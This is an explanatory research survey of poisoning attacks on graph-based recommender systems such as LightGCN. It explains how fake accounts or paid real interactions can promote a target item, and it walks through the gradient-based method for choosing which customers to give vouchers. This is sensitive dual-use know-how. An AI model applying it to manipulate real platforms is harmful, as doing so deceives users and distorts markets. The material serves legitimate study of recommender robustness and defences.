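# Adversarial attacks on graph-based recommender systems that have only interaction data

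## What is a recommender built only from interactions, and what can an attacker change in it?

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for each user from a catalogue too large to look through, such as books in a shop, stories in a news feed or films on a streaming service. Many of these systems use collaborative filtering, which means they base recommendations on the recorded behaviour of many users, without using descriptions of the users or the items. The method relies on the assumption that people who have behaved alike will keep making similar choices. If most customers who bought a certain tent also bought a certain stove, a shop can suggest the stove to the next buyer of the tent, even though its software has no record that both are camping gear.

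A recommender that relies on behaviour is also open to manipulation, because anyone who can open an account can add to the record. A seller who wants more people to see a product has a reason to do so. An adversarial attack on a recommender is a deliberate change to its input, meant to shift the recommendations in the attacker's favour. If the attacker changes the training data, researchers call the attack data poisoning or, in older work on fake customer profiles, shilling.

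### The interaction graph

Platforms record explicit feedback, such as star ratings, and implicit feedback, such as clicks, views and purchases. Most research on graph recommenders uses implicit feedback, with each user-item pair marked 1 if the user interacted with the item and 0 if no interaction is on record. When a pair is marked 0, the user may dislike the item or may never have seen it.

With M users and N items, the record forms a matrix R with M rows and N columns. Here is a very small one:

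| | Tent | Stove | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleo | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The same record makes an interaction graph, a two-sided graph in which each user and each item is a node and each recorded interaction is an edge. This one has six nodes and five edges. Edges run only between a user and an item, never between two users or two items. The adjacency matrix A lists every node against every other, so it contains R, the transpose of R (rows and columns swapped) and two blocks of zeros. In the order Ana, Ben, Cleo, tent, stove, novel, it is:

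$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}0&R\\R^{T}&0\end{pmatrix}=
\begin{pmatrix}
0&0&0&1&1&0\\
0&0&0&0&1&1\\
0&0&0&0&1&0\\
1&0&0&0&0&0\\
1&1&1&0&0&0\\
0&1&0&0&0&0
\end{pmatrix}
$$

An attacker can change these matrices by adding interactions or adding users. If the attacker pays Cleo to buy the tent, one entry of R changes from 0 to 1, and so do the two corresponding entries of A. If the attacker opens a new account, R gains a row, and A gains a row and a column.

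Real matrices are far larger and almost empty. Gowalla, a common test dataset from a former app where people checked in at places, has 29,858 users, 40,981 items and 1,027,370 interactions, so about 0.08% of the cells hold a 1. The average is about 34 interactions per user and 25 per item. Adding 25 edges to an average item would therefore double its interactions, and many items have far fewer than the average.

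### Why the nodes have no features

Graph neural networks, which are models that learn from graphs, were developed for problems where each node comes with information of its own, called node features. In a citation network, for example, each node is a scientific paper, and its features are the words of its title and abstract. He, Li and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *LightGCN* that a node in a collaborative filtering graph has only an identity number, which only distinguishes it from other nodes.

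The model uses this number to look up a row in a table. Each user and each item has its own row, which holds the embedding the model computes with, a vector of perhaps 64 numbers. The numbers in the embedding start out random, and training adjusts them. On Amazon-Book, a dataset with 52,643 users and 91,599 items, the table has 144,242 rows and about 9.2 million trainable numbers. Apart from the random start, every difference between the tent and the novel in the trained model comes from who interacted with them.

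An attacker cannot tamper with product text or pictures, because the model uses none, whereas attacks on classification graphs, such as the early method Nettack, can alter features as well as edges. *Revisiting Item Promotion in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (Wang, Liu and Shen, 2022) lists the lack of features among the reasons why recommenders are harder to attack. But the lack of features also helps the attacker, because the model has no description that could contradict a false interaction. If enough accounts interact with both a tent and a novel, the model treats the two as similar.

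### LightGCN

Researchers test most of these attacks on LightGCN, which He and colleagues published in 2020 as a simplified version of NGCF. *Neural Graph Collaborative Filtering* (Wang and He, 2019) had introduced NGCF to build the graph into the embeddings. He and colleagues removed parts of NGCF one at a time and measured recall@20, the share of a user's held-out interactions that appear among the top 20 recommendations. Removing the trainable weight matrices and the nonlinear function raised recall@20 from 0.1547 to 0.1742 on Gowalla and from 0.0330 to 0.0399 on Amazon-Book. Those operations help when nodes have rich features to transform, but here each node had only an ID, so they mainly made training harder.

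What remains is message passing, in which the model updates each node's embedding by averaging in those of its neighbours. Write $e_u^{(0)}$ and $e_i^{(0)}$ for the rows of user u and item i in the lookup table, $N_u$ for the items that u has interacted with, $N_i$ for the users who have interacted with i, and $d_u$ and $d_i$ for the sizes of these sets. One round, or layer, of LightGCN computes

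$$
e_u^{(k+1)}=\sum_{i\in N_u}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_i}}\,e_i^{(k)},\qquad
e_i^{(k+1)}=\sum_{u\in N_i}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_i}}\,e_u^{(k)} .
$$

Ana has two interactions, the tent has one and the stove has three. Her embedding after one layer is therefore 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 times the tent's plus 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 times the stove's. The weights need not add up to one, so this is only loosely an average. The stove counts for less because everybody has it, which makes it weaker evidence about Ana in particular. The weights also stop the embeddings from growing with each layer. When He and colleagues left the weights out entirely, training became numerically unstable.

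After a second layer, Ana's embedding includes information from Ben's and Cleo's, because all three interacted with the stove. After a third, it also includes information from the novel, which only Ben interacted with. The influence of an edge added by an attacker spreads along the same paths.

In matrix form a layer is a single multiplication. If D is the diagonal matrix of the nodes' degrees and $E^{(k)}$ stacks all the embeddings at layer k, then

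$$
E^{(k+1)}=\tilde A\,E^{(k)},\qquad \tilde A=D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}.
$$

With too many layers the embeddings grow too much alike, a problem that goes by the name of over-smoothing. LightGCN therefore does not rely on the last layer alone. It takes the plain average over all layers, including the starting one:

$$
e_u=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}e_u^{(k)},\qquad
e_i=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}e_i^{(k)} .
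$$

K here is the number of layers, and He and colleagues found that three usually suffice. (The same letter also stands for the length of a recommendation list, as in "top K". The two have nothing to do with each other.)

The predicted score of item i for user u is the inner product of their final embeddings, $\hat y_{ui}=e_u^{T}e_i$, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. With embeddings of only two numbers, a user at (1, 0.5) and an item at (0.8, −0.2) would have a score of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The system scores every item the user has not yet interacted with and recommends the K items with the highest scores.

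Training has to find starting embeddings that put the right items on top. LightGCN uses a loss from Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, short for Bayesian Personalized Ranking, who designed it for implicit feedback. It compares an item i that the user has interacted with against an item j that the user has not:

$$
L=\sum_{(u,i,j)}\ln\bigl(1+e^{\,\hat y_{uj}-\hat y_{ui}}\bigr)+\lambda\lVert E^{(0)}\rVert^{2} .
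$$

The sum runs over every user and every such pair of items. Suppose Ana's score for the tent is 2.0 and her score for the novel is 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so this pair adds about 0.20 to the loss. If the scores were swapped, it would add about 1.70, and training would raise the tent's score and lower the novel's. Each pair's contribution depends only on the difference between the scores, so the model learns to rank items rather than predict ratings. The last term, with a small weight λ, keeps the embeddings from becoming very large. In practice, the software samples pairs at random because going through all of them would take too long.

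This loss treats a fake account's click the same as a real customer's purchase. Each item the fake account clicks enters the sum as an i, and training raises that item's score relative to the items the account did not click.

LightGCN is often compared with matrix factorisation and NGCF. Matrix factorisation, the older standard, scores users and items directly from the lookup table without message passing, which amounts to LightGCN with zero layers. NGCF passes messages too, but it multiplies them by trainable matrices, adds the entry-by-entry product of user and item embeddings, applies a nonlinear function, and concatenates the layers' outputs instead of averaging them. Many newer models add contrastive learning, a further training objective, to LightGCN.

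### What the attacker wants

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by goal. A targeted attack aims to promote or demote a particular item, for all users or for some group, while an untargeted attack aims to make everyone's recommendations worse. Research on graph recommenders has focused most on promotion. The item being promoted is called the target item, and usually few people have interacted with it.

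Attacks that promote an item can also have different goals. Wang, Liu and Shen try to get the target item into as many users' recommendation lists as possible. The attacker in *On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering* (2023) picks one user and one item, and tries to raise the item in that user's ranking alone. This second problem is much narrower, and a large effect in it does not imply a large effect in the first.

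### Fake users and edge changes

Most attacks use fake users, which are accounts whose interactions the attacker chooses. The budget for these accounts is normally set as a percentage of the number of real users. On a platform with a million users, a budget of 1% means 10,000 accounts, and 0.05% means 500 (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *IndirectAD*). Sites limit how many accounts one device or internet address can register, and each account takes money and effort to run, so the number required may determine whether anyone would try the attack. Researchers usually cap the activity of each account as well. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), for instance, limits both the number of fake users relative to real ones and the number of interactions per fake user. The second limit matters because an account with thousands of clicks would be both powerful and easy to notice.

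The attacker can instead change edges, by getting a real user's interaction added or removed. The budget is then the number of entries of R that may change. Wang, Liu and Shen imagine a seller who sends vouchers to selected customers in return for a positive rating. The seller's difficulty is choosing which customers to ask. They argue that a platform can find and delete fake profiles because these differ statistically from real ones, whereas a customer with a voucher is a real person with a real history.

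*On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering* limits the attacker's changes around each user or item to a fixed fraction of its existing interactions. The attacker also may not add the edge between the chosen user and the target item, since that would make the attack trivial. Deletions are allowed, which is a strong assumption for an ordinary seller, who has few ways to erase a stranger's past purchase. Results that depend on deletions apply better to an intruder or an insider.

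A budget of 100 fake users and a budget of 100 edge changes give an attacker different amounts of power, because 100 fake users with 30 interactions each add 3,000 edges.

### Before or after training

An attack can reach the model at two different moments, and the choice affects the results a great deal.

In the first case, the model is not retrained after the attack. The lookup table $E^{(0)}$ stays fixed, but the platform runs message passing over the current graph, so a new edge changes $\tilde A$ and therefore the final embeddings. The attacker can then calculate the effect of a change quite directly. *On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering* uses this setting.

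In the second case, the retraining setting, the platform trains the victim model afresh on the changed graph before anyone measures the effect. The table itself now changes too, and nobody can read off in advance how. Wang, Yu and colleagues write the attacker's task as two nested optimisation problems. With R for the real interactions, $R_f$ for the attacker's, and θ for everything the model learns,

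$$
\max_{R_f}\;\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}(\theta^{*})\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}(\theta;R,R_f).
$$

Planning the attack involves two nested optimisation problems. The inner problem is the platform's ordinary training, which for LightGCN means minimising the BPR loss. The outer problem is finding fake interactions that make the trained model's output favourable to the attacker. Solving this exactly would require a complete training run for every candidate set of fake interactions, so attackers use approximations.

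Attacks that add fake users generally require retraining. A new account has no embedding in LightGCN's lookup table until the model is retrained, so before then it has nothing to pass along its edges. Models with node features can instead compute a new user's embedding from its features. Changing edges can in principle work with or without retraining, but an attack planned for a frozen model may weaken once the model is retrained.

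### How much the attacker knows

Attackers who cannot see the real system train a surrogate model on whatever data they have, find the interactions that work best against it, and then use those interactions on the victim model, the one the platform runs. Papers describe the attacker's knowledge as white-box, gray-box or black-box, but they define these terms differently. For example, *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) attacks a newer type of recommender with less information than most earlier "black-box" attackers had.

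| Work | Label | Knowledge of the data | Knowledge of the victim model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and Shen | white-box | the whole graph | the trained model, including its gradients |
| *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* | gray-box | all real interactions | none |
| *On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering* | black-box (white-box also tested) | the whole graph | none |
| Mao and colleagues | black-box | part of the interactions, or data from a closely related source | none |
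| Zhang and colleagues | black-box | the catalogue of items, but no user histories | only the top-K lists that it returns to queries |

The gray-box attacker in the second row and the black-box attacker in the third know essentially the same things. Assuming access to the complete graph is also generous, because shops do not publish who bought what in real time. Some have released large datasets for research, and Mao and colleagues use these releases to justify assuming partial access.

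### Counting success with HR@K

The usual measure of a promotion attack is the hit ratio at K (HR@K), the share of real users whose top K recommendations include the target item.

Suppose a platform has 10,000 real users and 40,000 items, and recommends 20 items to each user. Its lists have 200,000 places in total, so an average item appears in five users' lists, which is an HR@20 of 5/10,000 = 0.05%. An attacker whose target item starts at this average adds 100 fake users (a budget of 1%). After the platform retrains, the item appears in the lists of 250 real users, and its HR@20 is 250/10,000 = 2.5%. This is both a fifty-fold increase and a gain of 2.45 percentage points, so a paper that reports either figure should also give the starting HR@20 and the size of the catalogue.

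When an experiment has several target items, the hit ratio is the average over them. If a second item reached 50 users, the result would be 300/(10,000 × 2) = 1.5%. A longer list raises the hit ratio even when the attack is the same, so HR@50 and HR@10 are not comparable. HR@K also gives the same credit to first and last place on the list, so some researchers add measures that give more credit for a higher position. "Hit ratio" is also a common name for a measure of a recommender's accuracy, where the item is one that the user actually chose.

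### Who would gain

A promotion attack most obviously benefits the item's owner. Sellers earn more when more people see their products, and they may also profit from demoting a competitor's product. Wang, Yu and colleagues name rival platforms as the likely source of attacks that make recommendations worse overall. When the items are posts or news stories, the motive may be political, and Mao and colleagues cite fake accounts that have spread misinformation on Facebook and Twitter.

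Such accounts show that people will pay for false activity on a large scale, but not that anyone has planned that activity by optimising against a graph recommender. Research on defences has done little to settle whether anyone has. In *Attacks and Detections in Recommender Systems*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe that existing defence methods rarely deal with unlabelled data from real applications.

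### Graph collaborative filtering in 2026

Industry has been moving towards other designs. Sequential recommenders read a user's history in order and predict the next step. Generative recommenders produce the identifier of the next item piece by piece, much as a language model produces words. In *Gryphon* (2026), a single generative model replaced more than 15 sources of candidates in a week-long test in a music app, with no statistically significant change in the main engagement measure. Tencent is replacing its older pipeline with generative models part by part, and *TGR* (2026) describes the deployments so far as intermediate steps, not a complete replacement. Generative recommenders can still be poisoned. Zhang and colleagues promoted items in them with fewer than 1% synthetic interactions.

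Platforms still use graph models, mostly for retrieval, the early stage that narrows millions of items to hundreds or thousands before a second model ranks them. *RankGraph-2* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 20 launches of graph-based retrieval at Meta and describes it as a complement to generative models. Snapchat has used graph embeddings to recommend both content and friends, according to *GiGL* (2025).

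These large systems differ from LightGCN. Meta derives its edges from clicks, likes, shares and purchases alone, so false interactions could in principle enter the graph, but its nodes carry features, and it keeps only the heaviest edges of each node. Many of an attacker's edges might therefore never reach training. Li, Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese company NetEase designed the training method in *Proactive Dimension-Adaptive Denoising for Graph Collaborative Filtering via Representation Coherence* (2026) to fit production pipelines based on LightGCN, which implies that such pipelines exist. They call LightGCN the de facto standard on which researchers build new graph recommenders, and *Rethinking Contrastive Learning for Graph Collaborative Filtering* (2026) also treats it as the representative model. Attack results on LightGCN apply most directly to systems that keep its simple design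 and represent users and items only by their IDs. Even in those systems, getting a promoted item through retrieval only makes it a candidate, and the ranking model still has to place it where a user will see it.

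## How does one new interaction change what other users are shown?

When one person buys a product, a graph recommender may start showing it to other people. Collaborative filtering depends on this effect, and promotion attacks exploit it. The change is simple enough to calculate by hand on a graph of three users and three items.

### A worked example

Take a LightGCN with one layer, so that each final embedding is half the node's row in the lookup table plus half the message from its neighbours. The rows have two numbers each and stay fixed throughout the example:

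- users: u1 = (1, 0), u2 = (1, 0), u3 = (0, 1)
- items: a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), t = (0, 1)

We can read the first number as interest in camping and the second as interest in novels, although the numbers in real embeddings rarely have such clear meanings. The campers u1 and u2 have both bought tent a. The reader u3 has bought novels b and t, and t is the target item.

The only neighbour of t is u3, who has two interactions, so the message to t is (0, 1)/√(1·2) = (0, 0.71) and the final embedding of t is (0, 0.85). The final embedding of u1 is (0.85, 0). Their inner product is 0, so t scores 0 for u1. Since b also scores 0, the two novels are tied for this camper.

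Now the attacker persuades u2 to buy t, perhaps with a voucher. Both u2 and t then have two neighbours, and the message to t becomes

$$
\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\cdot2}}(0,1)+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\cdot2}}(1,0)=(0.5,\,0.5).
$$

The final embedding of t is now (0.25, 0.75). The embedding of u1 has not changed, so the score of t for u1 is 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 0.21. Since u1 already has the tent, t moves to the top of u1's list, although u1 has done nothing. Here are all nine scores before and after the purchase:

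| | a | b | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 1.03 → 0.94 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.21 |
| u2 | 1.03 → 0.83 | 0 → 0.21 | 0 → 0.38 |
| u3 | 0 → 0 | 1.03 → 0.94 | 1.03 → 0.83 |

The score of t for u3 has fallen, because t now has two neighbours and LightGCN gives less weight to each of its edges. This does not hurt the attacker, since u3 already has t and the system would not recommend it again. But other readers may not have bought t yet, and for one with final embedding (0, x), its score drops from 0.85x to 0.75x while that of b stays at 0.85x. The attacker has made t more competitive among campers but less so among readers.

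*How Does Message Passing Improve Collaborative Filtering?* (Ju, Shiao and colleagues, 2024) splits a one-layer score into four parts, which show where the 0.21 comes from. The first part compares the user with the item directly, as matrix factorisation does. The second compares the user with the item's other users, the third compares the item with the user's other items, and the fourth compares those other items with those other users. For u1 and t, the similarity between u1 and u2 contributes 0.125, and the similarity between the tent and u2 contributes about 0.09. The other two parts are zero.

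### Why unpopular items move most

The same calculation works for any new edge between a user v and the target t. Let $d_v$ and $d_t$ be their numbers of interactions before the change, and let $m_t$ be the message that t was already receiving. For a user u other than v who has not interacted with t, the score of t changes by

$$
\Delta\hat y_{ut}=\frac12\,e_u^{T}\left[\frac{e_v^{(0)}}{\sqrt{(d_t+1)(d_v+1)}}-\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{d_t}{d_t+1}}\right)m_t\right].
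$$

The first term in the brackets adds the new neighbour's embedding to the item's. It raises the score for users who resemble v and lowers it for users whose embeddings point the opposite way. The second term reduces the weight on the item's older neighbours.

Both terms shrink as the item becomes more popular. If t had started with 99 interactions instead of one, the first term would have raised its score for u1 by 0.03 instead of 0.21. The old message loses 29% of its strength when an item goes from one interaction to two, but only about 2% when it goes from 25 to 26. Each extra buyer therefore changes the scores of a little-known item more than those of a bestseller. Even a large rise in score may not get the item recommended, because it still has to outscore the last item on a user's list.

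The rise for u1 also depends on how active the new neighbour is. If u2 had already made 34 purchases, about the average for a Gowalla user, the rise would have been 0.05, because an active user's influence is spread over more edges. This comparison keeps u2's embedding the same, but in a trained model, active and inactive users also have different embeddings.

### What more layers do

Each additional layer carries the new edge's influence one step further and weakens it, because a path's weight is the product of its edge weights. Along the path t–u2–a–u1, the weight is 0.5 after one step, 0.25 after two and 0.18 after three. In *Collaboration-Aware Graph Convolutional Network for Recommender Systems*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) write the score of a many-layer LightGCN as a sum over pairs of nodes, one near the user and one near the item. Each pair's contribution depends on how similar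 the two nodes' starting embeddings are and on the weights of the paths leading to them.

In a real graph the weights fall much faster. With Gowalla's averages of 34 interactions per user and 25 per item, an edge has a weight of about 0.034 and a path of three edges about 0.00004. But three steps through one new buyer can lead to about 800 other users, so one interaction can affect many people very slightly.

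Two users also begin to influence each other when they share an item. He and colleagues worked out the strength of this link in the second layer as

$$
c_{v\to u}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\sum_{i\in N_u\cap N_v}\frac{1}{d_i}.
$$

Before the attack, u2 and u3 had no item in common, so the coefficient was 0. Afterwards they share item t, which raises the coefficient to 1/√4 × 1/2 = 0.25. Sharing an obscure item creates a stronger link than sharing a popular one.

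If the model is fixed, an attacker can use such formulas to test candidate edges quickly. Repeating the message passing for every candidate would take time proportional to the number of interactions in the graph. *On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering* gives a faster method for two-layer models, which corrects only the two-step paths that run through the ends of the new edge and then rescales for the changed degrees. The time this method takes to update one entry of the two-step matrix doesn't depend on the size of the graph.

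### What retraining adds

So far the lookup table has stayed fixed. When the platform retrains, it computes a new table from data that include the purchase by u2. *Pre-training for Recommendation Unlearning* (Chen, Xia and Huang, 2025), a paper on making trained models forget data, points out that an interaction in a graph recommender is both an edge for message passing and a positive example in the training loss. The worked example covers only the interaction's role as an edge.

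The second role gives the BPR loss a new comparison, in which u2 should prefer t to b. The two scores are 0.38 and 0.21, so this pair adds 0.62 to the loss. Writing σ(x) for 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the gradient of the pair's loss with respect to u2's final embedding is

$$
\bigl(\sigma(\hat y_{u_2t}-\hat y_{u_2b})-1\bigr)\,(e_t-e_b).
$$

The factor in front is about −0.46. Training moves against the gradient, so it pulls the embedding of u2 towards t and away from b. It also pulls t towards u2, which helps the attacker reach u1 because u1 resembles u2.

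Another comparison works against the attacker. Because u1 has bought a and not t, training adjusts the model to score a above t for u1. The new edge has narrowed the gap between those scores from 1.03 to 0.73, which raises the pair's loss from 0.31 to 0.39, so training now makes a stronger adjustment to widen the gap. On a real platform, few people have interacted with the target item, so nearly every user is in the same position as u1. The net result also depends on all the other comparisons.

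The purchase also affects training on the four older interactions, which all score lower than before, as the table shows, although none of them has changed. *Recommendation Unlearning via Influence Function* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the spillover influence of an interaction and distinguishes it from the direct influence of the interaction's own term in the loss. In matrix factorisation, an interaction has only direct influence. There, u2's purchase changes no one's scores until the platform retrains, but it can still affect u1's scores afterwards. Ju and colleagues prove that training with BPR has an effect similar to message passing even when the model does not use the graph.

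Retraining can increase, reduce or eliminate a new interaction's effect on what other users are shown. On Gowalla, seven edges that Wang, Liu and Shen chose using a fixed LightGCN put an item in the top 50 of 41.4 extra users on average before retraining and 23.4 after it. For seven random edges, the average rose from 0.7 to 8.8. The chosen edges were the best ones for a lookup table that retraining replaced, which probably explains much of the drop in their effect. The random edges had little effect through message passing alone, but retraining also used them as positive examples.

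Fixed and retrained models show a similar difference with ordinary interactions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues removed all the edges from a graph and put them back in stages. Accuracy rose as edges returned when they retrained the embeddings at each stage. But when they kept embeddings trained on the full graph, restoring the first 20% of one dataset's edges did not always improve accuracy. They suggest that the embeddings no longer fitted their neighbourhoods.

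Which case matters more depends on the platform. The review *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) calls it unrealistic to plan an attack as though the model's parameters never changed. That is a fair criticism of attacks meant to last. But if a platform updates its graph every hour and retrains once a week, users would see the fixed-model effect for days, which might be long enough for a seller's short promotion.

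### Planning for a model that does not exist yet

An attacker who plans for retraining faces the nested problem that Wang, Yu and colleagues wrote down for fake users, also called a two-level or bilevel problem. To cover edge changes as well, let R′ be the changed interaction matrix, $\mathcal B(R)$ the set of changes within the budget, and $S_t$ a measure of how widely the system recommends t to real users. The problem is then

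$$
\max_{R'\in\mathcal B(R)} S_t\bigl(\theta^{*}(R'),R'\bigr)
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\theta^{*}(R')=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}(\theta;R').
$$

For LightGCN, θ is the lookup table. The changed matrix R′ appears twice in the attacker's objective because it determines both the trained table and the graph the model uses to pass messages. An attack on a fixed model uses the old table θ*(R) instead of θ*(R′), so there is no inner problem to solve.

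On Gowalla, an attacker who may add seven edges to one item can choose the seven users in about 4 × 10²⁷ ways, far too many to try. Attackers therefore use gradients, treating the entries of R′ as continuous numbers and estimating how much each one would help. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, separate the gradient into two parts. In the notation used here, it is

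$$
\frac{dS_t}{dR'}=\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial R'}+\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial\theta^{*}}\,\frac{\partial\theta^{*}}{\partial R'} .
$$

The first part is the immediate effect through the graph, as in the worked example. The second is the effect of retraining. Tang and colleagues found that all the earlier optimised recommender attacks they examined had left out the second part. For matrix factorisation trained in the usual way, by small gradient steps, the first part is zero, so leaving out the second means that none of the effect is counted.

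Zügner and Günnemann (2019) had derived the same two-part gradient for classification graphs a year earlier, in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*. They treated the graph as a setting of the training procedure and calculated how changing it would affect the trained model. Because the model's parameters depend on the graph at every training step, the exact calculation has to go back through all the steps to the randomly initialized parameters.

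This takes a lot of memory. LightGCN has about 4.5 million trainable parameters on Gowalla, and training for a thousand passes over the data in batches of 1,024 interactions takes several hundred thousand steps. Storing all the parameters at each step would take on the order of ten terabytes. Attackers save memory by following only the last few steps, or by using a surrogate model in which the first part of the gradient is informative by itself.

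The influence function, a tool from statistics, estimates the result of retraining without following the steps at all. Zhang, Hu and colleagues use it to remove interactions from a trained model. With the sign reversed for an addition, the estimated change in the parameters is

$$
\theta^{*}(R')-\theta^{*}(R)\approx-\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\bigl(g_{\text{direct}}+g_{\text{spillover}}\bigr),
$$

where n is the number of interactions, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and the two g terms are the gradients of the direct and spillover changes in the loss. In their unlearning experiments this was more than 250 times faster than methods based on retraining, with similar recommendation accuracy. The estimate assumes that the change is small. Chen and colleagues argue that it is also inaccurate for models with contrastive learning, because these generate random versions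 of the graph during training.

Even an exact solution holds only for the surrogate model the attacker used to compute it, and the platform may retrain a model with a different structure.

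## Which real users' interactions would promote an item most?

A seller with a dozen vouchers to give away must choose which customers get them. Platforms face a legitimate version of this problem when they want a few people to rate a new item. *Budget-Constrained Item Cold-Start Handling in Collaborative Filtering Recommenders via Optimal Design* (2014) studies which users a platform should ask when it can ask only a fixed number. The simple rules it tests include choosing users at random and taking one user from each cluster of similar users. A mixed group suits the platform because it gives a more objective picture of the item, whereas the seller wants the item to appear in as many recommendation lists as possible.

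Wang, Liu and Shen used a trained LightGCN to calculate which real users' interactions would most promote a seller's item. Their attacker can see the whole graph and the model, and can persuade a small number of real users to interact with the target item.

### Scoring every candidate

To compare candidates, the attacker needs a number that rises as the target item t gets closer to more people's lists. The hit count itself won't do. It stays flat until t overtakes the last item on someone's list, and then it jumps by one. Wang, Liu and Shen replace it with a smooth objective. With M users, Ω_u for the K items the model currently recommends to user u, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) as before, it is

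$$
L_{\text{attack}}=\frac1M\sum_{u}\Bigl[\,w\ln\sigma(\hat y_{ut})-(1-w)\sum_{j\in\Omega_u,\;j\neq t}\ln\sigma(\hat y_{uj})\Bigr].
$$

The first term rewards a higher score for t, and the second penalises high scores for the items that t must displace. The weight w balances the two terms and is set to 0.5 in the experiments. In the example with the two campers, u2's purchase raises t's score for u1 from 0 to 0.21, which increases ln σ from −0.69 to −0.59.

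The attacker then computes the gradient of the objective with respect to each entry of R. Adding a missing interaction with a large positive gradient should help promote the item. With a budget of Δ edges, the attacker picks the Δ missing interactions with the largest positive gradients and sets their entries to 1. The method never removes an interaction, so the attacker could in principle bring about every change by offering users vouchers.

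For a one-layer LightGCN with a fixed lookup table, it is possible to work out what makes a good candidate. Leaving aside the candidate's own list and any changes to the competing items, the gradient for an edge between user v and item t is

$$
g_v=\frac{c}{\sqrt{d_v}}\,\bigl(e_v^{(0)}\bigr)^{T}\sum_{u}\bigl(1-\sigma(\hat y_{ut})\bigr)\,e_u+b ,
$$

where c is positive and both c and b are the same for every candidate. The sum is a single vector that points towards the people the seller hopes to reach. The best candidates have embeddings that point the same way and few other interactions. If two customers have the same embedding, the first part of the formula is twice as large for one with 9 interactions as for one with 36.

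The gradient only approximates the effect of adding an edge, because it describes a tiny change and a real edge is either present or absent. For u2's purchase, it predicts that t's score for u1 will rise by 0.43, twice the true increase, because the new edge also raises the degrees by which its weight is divided. This error shrinks as nodes gain interactions, and is about 5% for an item with 13 interactions and a user with 34. A bigger problem may be that the attacker picks all the edges from one gradient, without recalculating after each choice. Twelve similar customers can all have high gradients even if most would promote the item to the same people.

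### Leaving out users who cannot be won

Most users will never see an obscure item in their top 50, whatever the attacker does, but these users have the most weight in the objective. The factor 1 − σ(ŷ) is 0.95 for a user whose score for t is −3 and 0.05 for a user whose score is 3. Without a correction, the attacker would spend vouchers on slightly raising t's score for users who still won't see it.

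Wang, Liu and Shen describe the problem as noise, since each gradient sums contributions from every user. They use a mask to keep only the users for whom σ(ŷ_ut) is at least a threshold γ, which they set to 0.95 (a score of about 2.94). The mask determines whose lists count in the objective, but any user can still receive a voucher. The attack was weak at low thresholds and grew much stronger as they raised γ from 0.05 to 0.95.

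Item t can score high for a user and still be far from that user's top 50. Suppose t scores 3 for two users, and the fiftieth item scores 3.1 on one user's list and 6 on the other's. The mask keeps both users, although t is close to entering only the first user's top 50. A threshold on the gap between t's score and the fiftieth item's score would distinguish the two users.

### Why one column is enough

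On Gowalla, R has about 1.2 billion entries, so storing a four-byte gradient for each would take almost 5 gigabytes. Wang, Liu and Shen argue that the attacker needs only the gradients for the target item's column, which has 29,858 entries, because the most useful new edges all lead to t. Their program splits R into the columns before t, the column of t and the columns after it, and computes gradients only for the column of t.

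Their proof covers a one-layer model in which the inner product of every user's and every item's starting embedding approaches 1. A trained recommender doesn't meet this condition, because it has to score items differently for different users. Better support for considering only interactions with the target is their observation that the gradients were also largest in the target's column in well-trained models with several layers. The restriction also suits a seller, who can discount their own product but can't easily make people buy someone else's.

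### What a few vouchers achieved

Customers with vouchers shouldn't count as a success, because the seller has already paid for their attention. Wang, Liu and Shen therefore use the pruned hit number, PHN@50, which is the number of users with the target item in their top 50, excluding those who received new edges. If an item appears in 130 lists and 12 of them belong to customers with vouchers, its PHN@50 is 118. This is measured after the attack, so it includes any users who would have seen the item anyway.

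The experiments used Gowalla and Yelp2018, the latter with 31,667 users, 38,047 items and about 1.56 million interactions. On each dataset, the researchers randomly drew 30 target items from each of three popularity levels, the 10th, 30th and 50th percentiles. They tested two budgets at each level. The smaller budget raised an item's interactions to the number at the 65th percentile, and the larger raised them to the average. The budgets ranged from 3 to 12 added interactions on Gowalla and from 8 to 25 on Yelp2018. An average Gowalla item has about 25 interactions, so an item that needs 12 more to reach the average starts with at most 13. Adding those 12 takes only a small number of vouchers but roughly doubles the item's interactions.

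They compared the gradient method with three simple rules for choosing customers. These are the average PHN@50 values for Gowalla items at the 10th percentile:

| Who gets the vouchers | 7 edges, fixed model | 12 edges, fixed model | 7 edges, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random users | 0.7 | 0.5 | 8.8 |
| The most active users | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Users with the highest predicted scores for the item | 9.1 | 15.6 | 5.2 |
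| Users chosen by the masked gradient | 41.4 | 117.6 | 23.4 |

In the fixed model, adding edges from random customers was slightly harmful. Going from 7 random edges to 12 lowered the count, and the same happened at the other two levels of popularity. Each new edge weakens the item's existing edges, and a random customer seldom adds enough new support to make up for that. The most active users did even worse, because LightGCN divides an active user's influence among many items.

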